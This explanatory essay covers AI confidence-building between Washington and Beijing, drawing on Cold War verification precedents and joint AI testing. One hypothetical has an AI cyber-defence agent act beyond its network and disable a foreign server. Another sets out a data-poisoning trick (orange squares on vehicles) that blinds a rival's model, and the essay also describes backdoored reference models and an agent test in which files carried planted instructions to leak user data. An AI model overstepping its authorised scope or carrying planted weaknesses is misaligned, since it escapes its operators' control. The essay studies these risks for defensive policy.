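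Jiang also wants the two governments to prohibit AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and to protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. He asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the phrase to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. These limits would make an alert easier to interpret. If both countries have banned autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, any such attack is either a malfunction or a breach, and the government responsible has to say which.

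Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals, and Washington may resist anything that looks like regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails that might cost the United States its lead.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that people should judge the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control. The agreement limits neither country's AI, does not change the balance of power between them, and has no means of verification or enforcement. By this standard, the channel could succeed just by preventing a few misunderstandings. But a government could send a misleading alert without breaking any rule.

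### One alert, from detection to reply

Suppose an American AI agent defending a naval supply network in the Pacific detects probing from a server in southern China and disables the server. The Americans do not know that a Chinese early-warning radar sends its data through the same server. Chinese officers see the radar link fail and do not know why.

At 2:20, American operators notice that the agent has acted outside its own network. Their monitoring software's summary lists one affected server, but the full log shows three. This is the first false statement in the process, and no one intended to deceive.

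Officials must then decide whether to send an alert. They may prefer to wait, in case China never works out who was responsible. If they send one, they may be tempted to call the action "unauthorised". This would be literally true if nobody ordered it, but misleading if a commander had given the agent permission to strike back at intruders. A standard form could prevent this by requiring officials to state separately whether a person ordered the action, whether the rules allowed the agent to take it, and whether the agent is still running.

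The alert could include the server's address, the exact time of the action and the commands the agent used, which China could compare with its own records. Washington might not want to reveal the whole log, because that would expose its methods. It could instead send a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the log. An altered log would produce a different code, so if Washington later showed the log to Chinese experts, they could confirm that nobody had changed it since the alert. They could not tell from the hash whether Washington had falsified the log before then.

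The Americans could also announce that they will shut the agent down at 3:10. If its activity stops then, the Chinese learn that the Americans control the agent, but this doesn't show that the original action was an accident.

This evidence matters because an attacker would also claim an accident. Suppose Beijing initially thinks an accident and an attack equally likely, and that a government would claim an accident 95% of the time if it had one and 80% of the time if it had attacked. The message alone raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to 54%. Suppose also that a government telling the truth could provide matching records and a timed shutdown 90% of the time, while a lying one would be able and willing to do so only 20% of the time. The message and this evidence together raise the probability to 84%.

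A Chinese duty officer receives the alert at 2:50. Someone has to pass it to the officers watching the radar, or Beijing will repeat the mistake of 1995. Someone also has to enter it into any AI system assessing the failure, because the system may already have rated the failure as preparation for an attack. If Freeman is right, the duty officer will not dare to comment on the American explanation. But Chinese leaders could authorise a standard acknowledgement in advance, saying that Beijing has received the alert, is checking it and will write again by 4:00.

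China's full reply could also be self-serving. Beijing might exaggerate the damage to get more information about the agent, or hide the server's link to the radar. It could make the reply more credible by giving the times its systems failed and recovered. If those times showed failures on three servers, the American operators would have reason to check their software's summary against the full log.

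## What happens when rivals work from the same data?

In the example of the disabled server, each government has to check the other's explanation against its own records. Rivals can make this easier by agreeing in advance to work from the same records. They have done so with declared data, where each side reports on its own weapons, and with shared measurements, where both receive the same photographs or instrument readings. In both cases, they need a way to tell that the data are authentic and somebody to interpret them.

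### An agreed list of weapons

Soviet negotiators long avoided giving figures for their own nuclear forces. In a transcript held by the National Security Archive, an American research institute, one of them recalls that they waited for the Americans to offer numbers and then accepted or adjusted them. But when the two governments signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979, they also signed a database of their forces as of the previous November. If the negotiator remembers correctly, the Soviet entries may have started as American estimates that Moscow confirmed.

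The database listed 1,054 land-based missile launchers, 656 submarine launchers and 574 heavy bombers for the United States, 2,284 in all. The Soviet Union had 1,398, 950 and 156 in the same categories, or 2,504. The treaty's ceiling was to fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981, so anyone could calculate that the Soviet Union would have to give up 254 and the United States 34.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States relied on its own satellites rather than the Soviet figures to catch cheating. The database was meant to keep both sides applying the treaty's rules the same way. Under one rule, if either side had ever tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. Analysts could then agree on a total without knowing what was inside each missile.

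The United States and the Soviet Union took questions about compliance to the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum they had set up in 1972. In 1973 the Americans asked about new Soviet silos that might have been for extra missiles. The Soviet side replied that they were for launch control, and American intelligence later agreed. Moscow complained about shelters that blocked the view of American Minuteman silos from space, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. Both governments knew that the new Soviet silos existed, and the commission gave the Soviet Union a place to explain what they were for.

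### A missile test on tape

During a test flight, a missile broadcasts *telemetry*, which is measurements such as its acceleration and when its stages separate. SALT II banned encrypting telemetry whenever this would impede verification, which left room to argue about what counted as impeding. Ronald Reagan cited encryption among the Soviet violations when he abandoned the treaty's limits in 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

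The START I treaty of 1991 made the rules much more exact. Under its *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the side that tested a missile had 50 days, later extended to 65, to hand over recordings of everything the missile had broadcast. Each country also had to supply and install equipment for the other to play the tapes, and offer training and spare parts.

A recording is of little use without the rules for decoding it. The eight digits 11111011, for example, mean 251 as an ordinary binary number, but −5 in one common way of writing negative numbers and −123 in another. The protocol therefore required the testing side to explain how it had arranged and encoded the data, including negative values. The details still needed attention in 1997, when the United States promised to supply the format of measurements that took up more than one "word" of data, as recorded in the U.S. Department of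 Defense's *Annex to the U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XVI* (1997).

The testing side also had to provide a profile of the missile's acceleration, with at least five readings a second and a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared. Analysts could use the profile to study how much the missile carried. In a simplified case, an upper stage releases a warhead while its engine's thrust stays constant. If the stage's acceleration rises from 5.0 to 5.5 metres per second squared, it has lost about 9% of its mass, since 1 − 5.0/5.5 is about 0.09.

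The receiving side did not have to trust the tapes, because it could also record the broadcasts with its own antennas. A declassified memo from the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency, shows that officials wanted the tapes to supplement this interception, which they called adequate but not robust. When a warhead re-enters the atmosphere, hot gas around it blocks radio signals, so the treaty allowed the missile to store measurements from this period on board. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the warhead also had to broadcast before and after the blackout where possible, so that the other side could check that the tape was authentic.

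If a tape was incomplete or unreadable, the receiver had 45 days to complain. The sender then had 30 days to explain the fault or provide a new copy, and any remaining dispute could go to the treaty's commission. The receiver could therefore report a bad recording without accusing the sender of cheating.

Under START I, a country sharing missile-test data had to identify only the measurements needed to work out acceleration, stage separation and warhead releases, and could encrypt some others in a few tests. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, neither side could publish the other's data, so outside experts could not check either government's conclusions. Verifying New START's limits did not require telemetry, but the two countries agreed to exchange it on up to five launches a year to increase openness, according to *New START Treaty and Telemetry*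 (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation.

### Photographs for both sides of the Sinai

In August 1970 Israel and Egypt stopped fighting along the Suez Canal, and American U-2 aircraft photographed the ceasefire zone. The pictures apparently supported Israel's charge that Egypt was building up its forces there, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Nixon Administration Convinced of Accuracy of Israeli Cease-Fire Violation Charges*. But Egypt had never accepted the flights. According to the agency's *Cairo Balks at U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance of Cease-Fire Zone*, the Egyptian newspaper *Al Ahram* said the ceasefire provided only for Egypt and Israel to watch each other.

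After the 1973 war, the United States made its reconnaissance flights part of the settlement between Israel and Egypt. In the January 1974 *Memorandum of Understanding Between the U.S. Government and the Government of Israel*, it said it would fly about every ten days to two weeks and give photographs to both countries. The *Interim Agreement between Israel and Egypt* (1975) raised the frequency to every seven to ten days. Either country or the UN force could ask for an earlier flight, and the United States had to send the results to both countries and the UN's chief coordinator.

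In *Sensors in the Sinai*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, Vannoni (1998) says that under the 1974 agreement the Americans shared their results selectively, and with the UN first. Access was therefore probably less equal than promised, at least in the early years.

The 1975 agreement soon produced a dispute over what the photographs showed. It allowed Egypt eight battalions in a zone near the front. Israel counted at least six over the limit, while UN observers, supported by American intelligence, counted three over and later only one. Some of the photographs were blurred, and the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* accused the Americans of blurring them to hide Egyptian troops. Washington denied it, and the two governments later agreed that clouds had caused the blurring. Israeli and American officers then began interpreting new photographs together, according to the Jewish Telegraphic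 Agency's *U.S., Israel to Jointly Interpret Satellite Photographs of Sinai*.

Joint reading was a sensible remedy because it let the analysts argue over a particular vehicle or tent instead of a total. But the report mentions no Egyptian officers being present. Calming one party by giving it a closer relationship with the collector could make the other party suspicious.

American civilians also ran ground sensors at two strategic mountain passes to detect vibration, sound, metal and heat. Vannoni reports an average of 200 sensor activations a day over almost four years, or roughly 287,000 in total. Most had innocent causes, and the Americans reported only 90 violations, about one for every 3,200 activations. They attributed 67 to Israel, two to Egypt and the rest to unidentified aircraft or people. A joint commission of the parties resolved all 90.

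Vannoni calls the monitoring a major contributor to the peace treaty of 1979. It probably helped, especially by giving Israel enough early warning that it could leave the passes. But Egypt already wanted to regain its territory and build closer ties with Washington, and Vannoni cites an Israeli analyst, Itshak Lederman, who thought the signatories' political interests mattered most. The monitoring also needed a wealthy outsider that both sides could accept. The ground system alone cost the United States $92.7 million.

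### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, which 34 countries eventually joined, let members collect images themselves, without relying on an outsider, by flying unarmed aircraft over one another's whole territory. They made more than 1,500 flights after it took effect in 2002. All members could examine each type of aircraft and its sensors before certifying them. The treaty limited optical cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to recognise a tank but not to study its equipment. Officers from the observed country flew on the aircraft, and their government received a copy of the images, which any other member could also buy.

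American satellites took sharper pictures than Open Skies aircraft, but the United States often could not show them to its allies, let alone to Russia. Open Skies photographs were unclassified, so Poland, Canada and Russia could all examine the same evidence. Each country still had to interpret the photographs itself, and the treaty did not require them to agree.

The main disputes were over access. From 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, saying that a long Polish flight had disrupted air traffic. It also refused flights near Georgia's borders with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which it recognises as independent states. The United States restricted Russian flights in return, including over Hawaii. In 2019 Russia blocked part of a flight over a large military exercise, the kind of event its neighbours wanted to see.

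The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and it left that November. It objected to Russia's restrictions on flights and complained that Russia appeared to be using images from its own flights to choose targets in the United States and Europe. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass data from flights over Russia to the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021.

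Russia's breaches and poor relations explain the United States' departure better than the targeting complaint does. The complaint is plausible, since a photograph of a power station can help a missile planner, but by 2020 commercial satellites could take pictures as sharp as the treaty's cameras, so leaving gave the United States little extra protection. The smaller members lost more than the United States did, because most had no spy satellites of their own.

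### One network and many judgements

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its monitoring network has operated for years. The network is planned to have 337 facilities worldwide, which detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air or collect radioactive particles. A centre in Vienna sends their data to the countries that have signed the treaty. The centre's computers produce lists of possible events, its analysts correct the lists, and the centre marks events that look natural. Each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

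Stations digitally sign their data so that recipients can detect any later change. Equipment at the stations also reveals tampering. These precautions matter because host countries usually operate the stations themselves.

North Korea's nuclear test of September 2017 shows how much a common measurement can help. South Korea estimated the yield at 50 kilotons from its own magnitude reading of 5.7. Japan raised its estimate to 160 kilotons after the Vienna centre revised its magnitude to 6.1. The curve given earlier for the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan converts these magnitudes to about 46 and 160 kilotons. Seoul and Tokyo may therefore have used much the same formula, and nearly all of the gap between their estimates may have come from the magnitudes. A shared reading would have brought the estimates closer, but it would not have settled which formula suited the rock in North Korea.

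Stations in the network can also stop sending data to Vienna, as several Russian radiation stations did in August 2019 after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile-testing range on the White Sea. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary. Signatures could not solve this problem, because they protect only the data that a station sends. But the other members could see that readings were missing, which drew attention to the accident.

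### The early-warning centre that never opened

In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would exchange information from their missile-warning systems. A report would give the time and area of a launch, the general type of missile, its direction and where it was likely to land. If one side's radar crews saw something alarming, as the Russians had in 1995, they could find out within minutes whether the other side's system had detected it too.

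About twenty Russian officers joined American officers at an air base in Colorado for several weeks around New Year 2000, because many people feared that computers would misread the year and produce false missile warnings. The Russians watched launch information from American sensors and had direct lines to Moscow. On New Year's Eve the sensors detected three short-range missiles that Russia had fired at Chechnya, and nobody mistook them for an attack on the United States.

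The permanent centre never opened. The two governments could not agree on whether Russia would tax the American equipment or who would pay if the work caused damage. They were quarrelling over American missile defences before they could settle these questions. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev revived the plan in 2009 without result.

Bad relations cannot be the whole explanation, because the temporary centre opened within a year of NATO's war against Yugoslavia, during which Russia had suspended its cooperation. That centre had a fixed deadline. It used only American data, so Russia had little to disclose, and it was on American soil, so Russian customs had nothing to tax. It operated during a quiet few weeks, so it showed that such a centre could run, but not how it would cope with a crisis.

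| Arrangement | Who collected | Who received | Who interpreted | Check on authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II database | Each side, on itself | Both sides | Both, by agreed counting rules | Each side's own satellites |
| START I flight data | The side testing the missile | The other side | The receiver, with a supplied key | Broadcasts the receiver had recorded |
| Sinai flights | The United States | Israel, Egypt and the UN | Each party, later with some joint reading | Trust in Washington, and UN inspectors on the ground |
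| Open Skies | The observing state | Observer and host, others on request | Each member | Certified sensors, with the host's officers on board |
| Test-ban network | Stations run mostly by their host countries | All signatories | The Vienna centre, then each state | Digital signatures and tamper detection |
| Moscow early-warning centre (planned) | Each side's warning system | Both sides | Each side, before and after sharing | Each side's own sensors |

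Few of these arrangements relied mainly on trusting whoever supplied the data. Even for the Sinai flights, a party that doubted the American photographs could ask the UN to check on the ground.

### Why governments share so little

Data that reassure a rival can also help it attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other wants to be sure that it has not. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, a deal deters cheating if

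[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of the deal that a cheating state would lose, *G* is what it would gain from the new weapons, and *k* is their cost. Suppose λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. The right side is 5, so the part in brackets must be at least 0.5 to deter cheating, which requires τ to be at least about 0.44.

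The inspected state can also accept only so much monitoring. If monitoring shows the rival where to strike or how weak the inspected state's defences are, the rival may do better by breaking the deal and attacking. Suppose this happens once τ rises above 0.3. Then no level of monitoring satisfies both governments, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race. A better inspection method that raised the safe limit to 0.5 would make a deal possible.

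Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but he still obstructed inspectors. The most contentious sites were his palaces and the office that both hid his weapons programmes and organised his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Obstruction usually deserves suspicion, but in this case he seems to have been protecting himself.

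Britain faced a milder version of this problem between the world wars. It resisted inspections of its army and air force because they would have revealed what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have stopped believing Britain could defend it. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count.

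Governments sometimes find ways to verify each other's compliance without exposing their own secrets. In the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own secret sites. The final treaty relied on narrower checks, including a sensor at a Soviet factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

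A government that dislikes a deal for other reasons can also claim that monitoring is too dangerous. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to an agreement before they can usefully discuss how to enforce it. War on the Rocks adds that states have sometimes reached agreements even in tense periods. Coe and Vaynman explain well why states reject particular inspections, but their theory is less helpful in explaining why a state gives up an arrangement it has accepted for years, as Washington did with the Open Skies Treaty.

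AI affects this trade-off in both directions. Software that finds launchers in a government's own satellite pictures reduces that government's need for a rival's help, but software can also extract more from shared pictures. One photograph of an airbase shows where the aircraft are parked, while a system with five years of such photographs might learn when crews change over and which hangars usually stand empty. A resolution that was safe when Open Skies negotiators chose it in 1992 may be less safe now. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that deals become harder to sustain as false alarms grow more common, because a state that has kept its word may then suffer as if it had cheated.

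### Ways to share less, and what they cost

Negotiators can limit how sharp the images are, as Open Skies did. But two AI systems are more likely to disagree about a ten-pixel smudge than about a clear picture of a tank.

Delay protects information that loses its value quickly, such as the position of a mobile launcher. START I's 65-day delay did no harm because a missile's design changes slowly. In a crisis, though, a two-month-old photograph would be useless. Advance notice has a similar drawback. Open Skies gave the host at least 72 hours' warning before the observing team arrived, which was long enough to drive vehicles under a roof.

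A third party could collect everything and tell each side only whether the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman say this would in principle remove the trade-off, but only if both sides believe that the third party is impartial and that no spy service has penetrated it. Iraq had good reason to doubt this. The method also withholds the underlying data, so a government that disagrees with the verdict has nothing to analyse.

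The sensor can also be used to settle one narrow question, like the one at the Soviet missile factory. This is probably the safest method for the host, but it reveals nothing about weapons the negotiators did not think to ask about.

### A shared archive for national AI systems

Suppose states A and B have each agreed to keep no more than 75 tanks in a strip on their own side of the border, the same limit as in the 1975 Sinai agreement. Each has its own AI system for reading images. They could set up a shared data arrangement in five steps.

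1. They choose two commercial satellites and fix the resolution at 50 centimetres. Each side lays out panels of known size on the ground so that both can test the cameras. The satellites photograph both strips at times that neither government knows in advance.
2. Two sealed signing devices, one built by each government, process every image before anyone sees it. Each device computes a hash of the image, its time and its location, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signatures with the matching public keys. To forge an image, a state would need both secret keys.
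3. Every image goes into an archive, and each government keeps a full copy. Each day's entry includes the hash of the day before, so nobody can quietly remove or replace an old picture. Clouds and equipment failures get entries too. Because both sides download everything, neither can tell which pictures interest the other.
4. Each government runs its own AI system on its own computers, adding whatever secret intelligence it likes. Every week it lists the tanks it has found, with an image number, a position and a probability for each. It sends the other side a hash of this list before either side reveals its own, so that neither can adjust its answer to match or embarrass its rival.
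5. A standing commission compares the lists and takes up the differences. It can order another photograph, ask analysts from both sides to read an image together, or send a small team to the site.

In one week, A's system finds 83 tanks on B's side, while B says it has 75. The lists show which eight objects are in dispute. A's system labels five of them as tanks, but B says they are recovery vehicles, which tow damaged tanks and have no gun turret. An extra photograph supports B, because it was taken in low sunlight, when a turret would cast a long shadow, and shows no such shadow. The recorded times show that two more are tanks that A's system counted twice because they moved between pictures. The shared image of the last object shows only a camouflage net, but A's list gives it a 0.9 probability of being a tank because A knows about it from a secret satellite.

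The two governments have used the archive to settle seven of the eight cases. In the last one, they have different evidence, and signing more files will not change that. A has to choose between revealing what its satellite can do, asking for a visit without saying why, and letting the matter drop.

Because of the archive, A and B both know that the images are authentic and that they are arguing about the same objects. They can usually tell whether they disagree because one side has extra evidence or because their systems interpret the same images differently. Without the archive, B might have accused A of inventing eight tanks, and A might have suspected B of hiding them. But the archive cannot show which system is generally more reliable, why B has moved its tanks near the border, or what B keeps outside the strip. Fey and Ramsay showed that learning one new fact can even push two governments'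 estimates of the military balance further apart.

### Selective and poisoned data

If the satellites passed over at noon every tenth day, B could exceed the limit and hide its extra tanks in barns on those mornings. Random timing makes this much harder. If each pass has a 30% chance of catching the extra tanks, B's probability of escaping detection over twelve independent passes is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%.

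A state can also withhold data and blame a fault, so the archive should record gaps. Neither side could treat one missing day as a violation, since weather or a broken part could explain it. But the agreement could let the commission send a team to any place that the satellites had not photographed for ten days. That would give less reason for suspicions like those *Haaretz* voiced about the blurred pictures of the Sinai.

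Poisoned data would be harder to notice, because every file could be authentic. Suppose B paints an orange square on the roof of each recovery vehicle and declares these vehicles truthfully for a year. A trains its model on the archive, using B's declarations as labels. The model may learn that an orange square means "not a tank", because this rule fits every example. B then paints orange squares on thirty new tanks. A's system misses them and reports that B is within the limit, even though the cameras are working and the signatures are valid.

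A could protect itself by training only on labels that its own analysts or inspectors had confirmed. It could also keep a second model that had never been trained on the archive, and have a person check any vehicle that the two models labeled differently. A would lose some of the archive's value as training material, but these precautions would help even if B had no plan to deceive anyone, because a model can learn a misleading shortcut from honest data too.

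## Could rivals test AI systems together without giving away secrets?

In the tank example, A and B could use the shared archive to see which eight objects they disagreed about, but not whose system is generally more reliable. To find that out, they would have to try both systems on cases with known answers. Testing the systems together is riskier than sharing photographs, because a rival that learns which cases a system gets wrong also learns how to fool it.

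### What each side has proposed

Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected Washington and Beijing to share testing practices, but he did not say which ones. The Straits Times reported that he spoke of testing advanced models "before their release", which suggests he meant commercial models rather than military ones.

CSIS had gone further in May, calling for shared benchmarks. It wanted each government to test any AI system that supports nuclear, military or crisis decisions before putting it into service. The tests would look for a bias towards escalation, unequal treatment of different countries, invented facts when evidence is uncertain, and vulnerability to prompts written to mislead the model. They would also check whether people keep control of the decision. Neither government would have to share its model weights, source code, classified data or military procedures.

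CSIS based its appeal on preview figures about Chinese models that its final benchmark did not confirm, but the case for testing does not depend on Chinese models being worse. A bigger limitation is that most of these tests, like the CSIS benchmarks, assess the advice models give rather than their factual accuracy.

Some scholars in the United States and China want to start with testing practices. Replying to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, suggested exchanging principles and documented processes for testing military AI, but "not code". *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes the views of several scholars in China, none of whom speaks for the Chinese government. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University favours joint discussions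 of evaluation and safety testing. Qi Haotian of Peking University thinks the two countries might one day share testing practices in a limited way. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, advises against rushing into technical cooperation on military matters.

CNAS (2026) expects less, predicting that the two countries "will not resolve their disagreements or cooperate jointly", though talks might still help prevent a crisis. But some useful testing needs very little joint work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes collaboration, in which the parties work together, from coordination, in which they pursue an agreed goal separately. Two governments could coordinate by running the same tests separately, without meeting.

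### Five designs

The table lists five designs for a joint evaluation, starting with those that need the least joint work.

| Design | What a government would learn | What it would reveal | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of test methods | How its rival looks for errors | Which errors it worries about | Describe tests it does not run |
| Public cases, run privately | How well its own system does | Almost nothing | Supply cases with false answers |
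| Exchange of results | Where the two systems differ | Which kinds of case its system gets wrong | Have analysts write the answers, or use another model |
| Sealed facility | Whether its rival's system passes on unseen cases | A pass or a fail, if the seal holds | Bring a system it does not use, or rig the equipment |
| Jointly built reference model | How an action looks to a model both sides know | Training methods and labelled data | Plant a hidden weakness in the model |

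Rivals could share their testing methods, including how they choose cases, who decides the correct answers, and what error rate keeps a system out of service. Some of this is already public. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) draws on 240 practices extracted from 26 documents, with a focus on the United States, Britain and NATO.

There is also a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets.

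AI testers would have to keep some methods secret, because techniques that get a model's best performance in a test can also make the model more useful to a rival. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks.

To test with public cases, the two governments agree on the evidence and the right answers, then each runs its own system and keeps the results private, so neither learns anything about the other's system. If both correct their systems against the same known outcomes, their estimates should move closer together. But neither would know whether the other had made those corrections, so a general who disperses troops would still have to guess how the rival's system will classify the move.

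Exchanging results would fill part of that gap. Both governments could open a sealed set of 1,000 cases at the same moment and have ten minutes to exchange hashes of their answers, as with the tank lists. The short deadline would leave analysts little time to write the answers themselves. A state could still use a better model than the one its military relies on, or a worse one to make its rival underestimate it.

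A reference model would help senders most. Before dispersing its troops, a government could describe the move to the model and see how alarming the model rated it. Its rival could run the same model alongside its own system. But each side could use its copy to practise deception in private, and either could have slipped misleading examples into the model's training data, like the orange squares on the recovery vehicles. The rival's leaders might also ignore the model.

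Bucknall and colleagues' analysis supports starting with the designs that need less joint work. They ask whether each kind of cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or create opportunities for sabotage. They judge that rivals could most easily share protocols (written procedures and definitions) and research on verification mechanisms, such as ways to check a claim about how much computing power went into a model. Shared infrastructure and evaluations are harder, partly because a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built software.

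Researchers who considered cooperation on AI safety see limited risk in rivals writing a benchmark together, and more in joint exercises that give a partner special access to models or equipment. Any joint test would probably be more sensitive if it involved military intelligence systems.

### What happened when friendly governments tested together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

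The network has published three joint testing exercises. The first was a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). The third tested agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out a task.

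*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise in detail. In the part led by Singapore, two models each attempted 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of private information. They did this in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as one for a fake passport. Others looked innocent but led the model to a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. Averaged over the languages, one model behaved safely on about 46% of tasks and the other on about 23%.

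Human annotators and two other AI models judged what the agents had done. One AI judge disagreed with the humans in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI judges were generally more lenient than the humans, but stricter in Mandarin. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless.

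The human annotators also disagreed with each other about the same agent's actions. They had to decide, for example, whether it was acceptable to send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. When a case was unclear, some chose pass or fail anyway, while others were quicker to mark it not applicable.

Rivals would agree more easily on whether a photograph shows a tank than on whether an agent behaved safely. But these testers were mostly partners with no military secrets at stake, and they still recommended settling ambiguous cases before the test. Their samples were also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about eight points, so two governments could easily argue over a difference caused only by chance.

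Britain led the other half of the exercise, in which British, Australian and EU testers gave two more models the same cybersecurity puzzles. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one model became less accurate as testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, while the other hardly changed. The models had run into bugs in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Rivals who did not agree on such details could mistake a difference in test conditions for a difference between their systems.

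The United States and China would also argue over who runs the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that in all three exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing them. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and Kenya had no control over the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether Kenya had chosen this division of work. Neither the United States nor China would accept Kenya's limited role in a test led by the other.

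The United States took no part in the third exercise, but it hosted a network meeting in December 2025. Its standards agency, NIST (2026), says the American testing centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Beijing could reasonably see it as a group of American partners, so tests between the United States and China would probably need a separate forum.

Rivals could still borrow from the network's first guidance document, which covers choosing benchmarks, making settings and scoring comparable, and keeping logs. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute has suggested publishing a test's purpose and methods while withholding dangerous material such as cyberattack data.

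### How nuclear inspectors hide a measurement

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, because a precise measurement of a warhead component can reveal how the weapon works. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way for inspectors to check plutonium from dismantled warheads. Shea (2001), who headed the IAEA's office for the project, explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that every method considered could expose secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

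They therefore agreed on an *information barrier*, a system that takes the measurement, compares it with a public reference value and shows only the outcome. For example, a detector might measure radiation from a closed container, and a computer behind the barrier would work out the mass of the plutonium. Inspectors would learn only whether the mass was above or below the reference value. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, the system would check the mass, the mix of isotopes and whether plutonium was present. A security device would shut the system down if anyone opened it.

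Both the inspected state and the IAEA had to trust the barrier. Russia, for instance, had to be sure that the equipment would not leak its secrets, so Russian workers would build it and Russian officials would certify it. The IAEA then had to be sure that Russia had not built a machine that always reported a pass. It planned to test the machine on reference samples, some of which should pass and some fail, but a rigged machine could recognise the samples and give correct results only for them. Shea called proving that the equipment was genuine the IAEA's most challenging task. The initiative ended in 2002 as politics changed in both countries, though scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

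Britain and Norway, though allies, also found it hard to trust the same device. They began building an information barrier together in 2007, as Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes. It used ordinary commercial electronics and checked whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed threshold. They tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and tested an improved version on standard samples in 2014.

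In a 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear site, where Britain played the fictional nuclear state of Torland. For security reasons, the hosts would not explain how the warhead containers were made or provide plans of the building. The inspectors could not judge whether their seals and detector would work on the containers, and they worried that the hosts might "spoof" the measurement. They left without a suitable inspection plan. Seven years after the project began, the information barrier worked in a laboratory, but the two countries were still studying how to interpret its results on unknown objects in the field.

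Random selection can reduce the problem. Suppose the host builds 20 identical machines. The inspectors choose ten at random to take apart before any secret material goes near them, then choose one of the other ten at random for the measurement. If the host has rigged one machine, the chance that the inspectors miss it and then use it is 1/2 × 1/10, or 5%. Rigging more machines doesn't help the host, because the inspectors become more likely to find one. This works only if taking a machine apart would expose the tampering, which is doubtful for a change hidden inside a chip.

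In a sealed AI test, state A would load its model into a machine, and state B would load 500 cases with an answer key. The machine would report only whether the model got at least 90% right, then erase everything. Neither state would see what the other had loaded. Bucknall and colleagues note that early trials suggest testers can keep test data private in this way.

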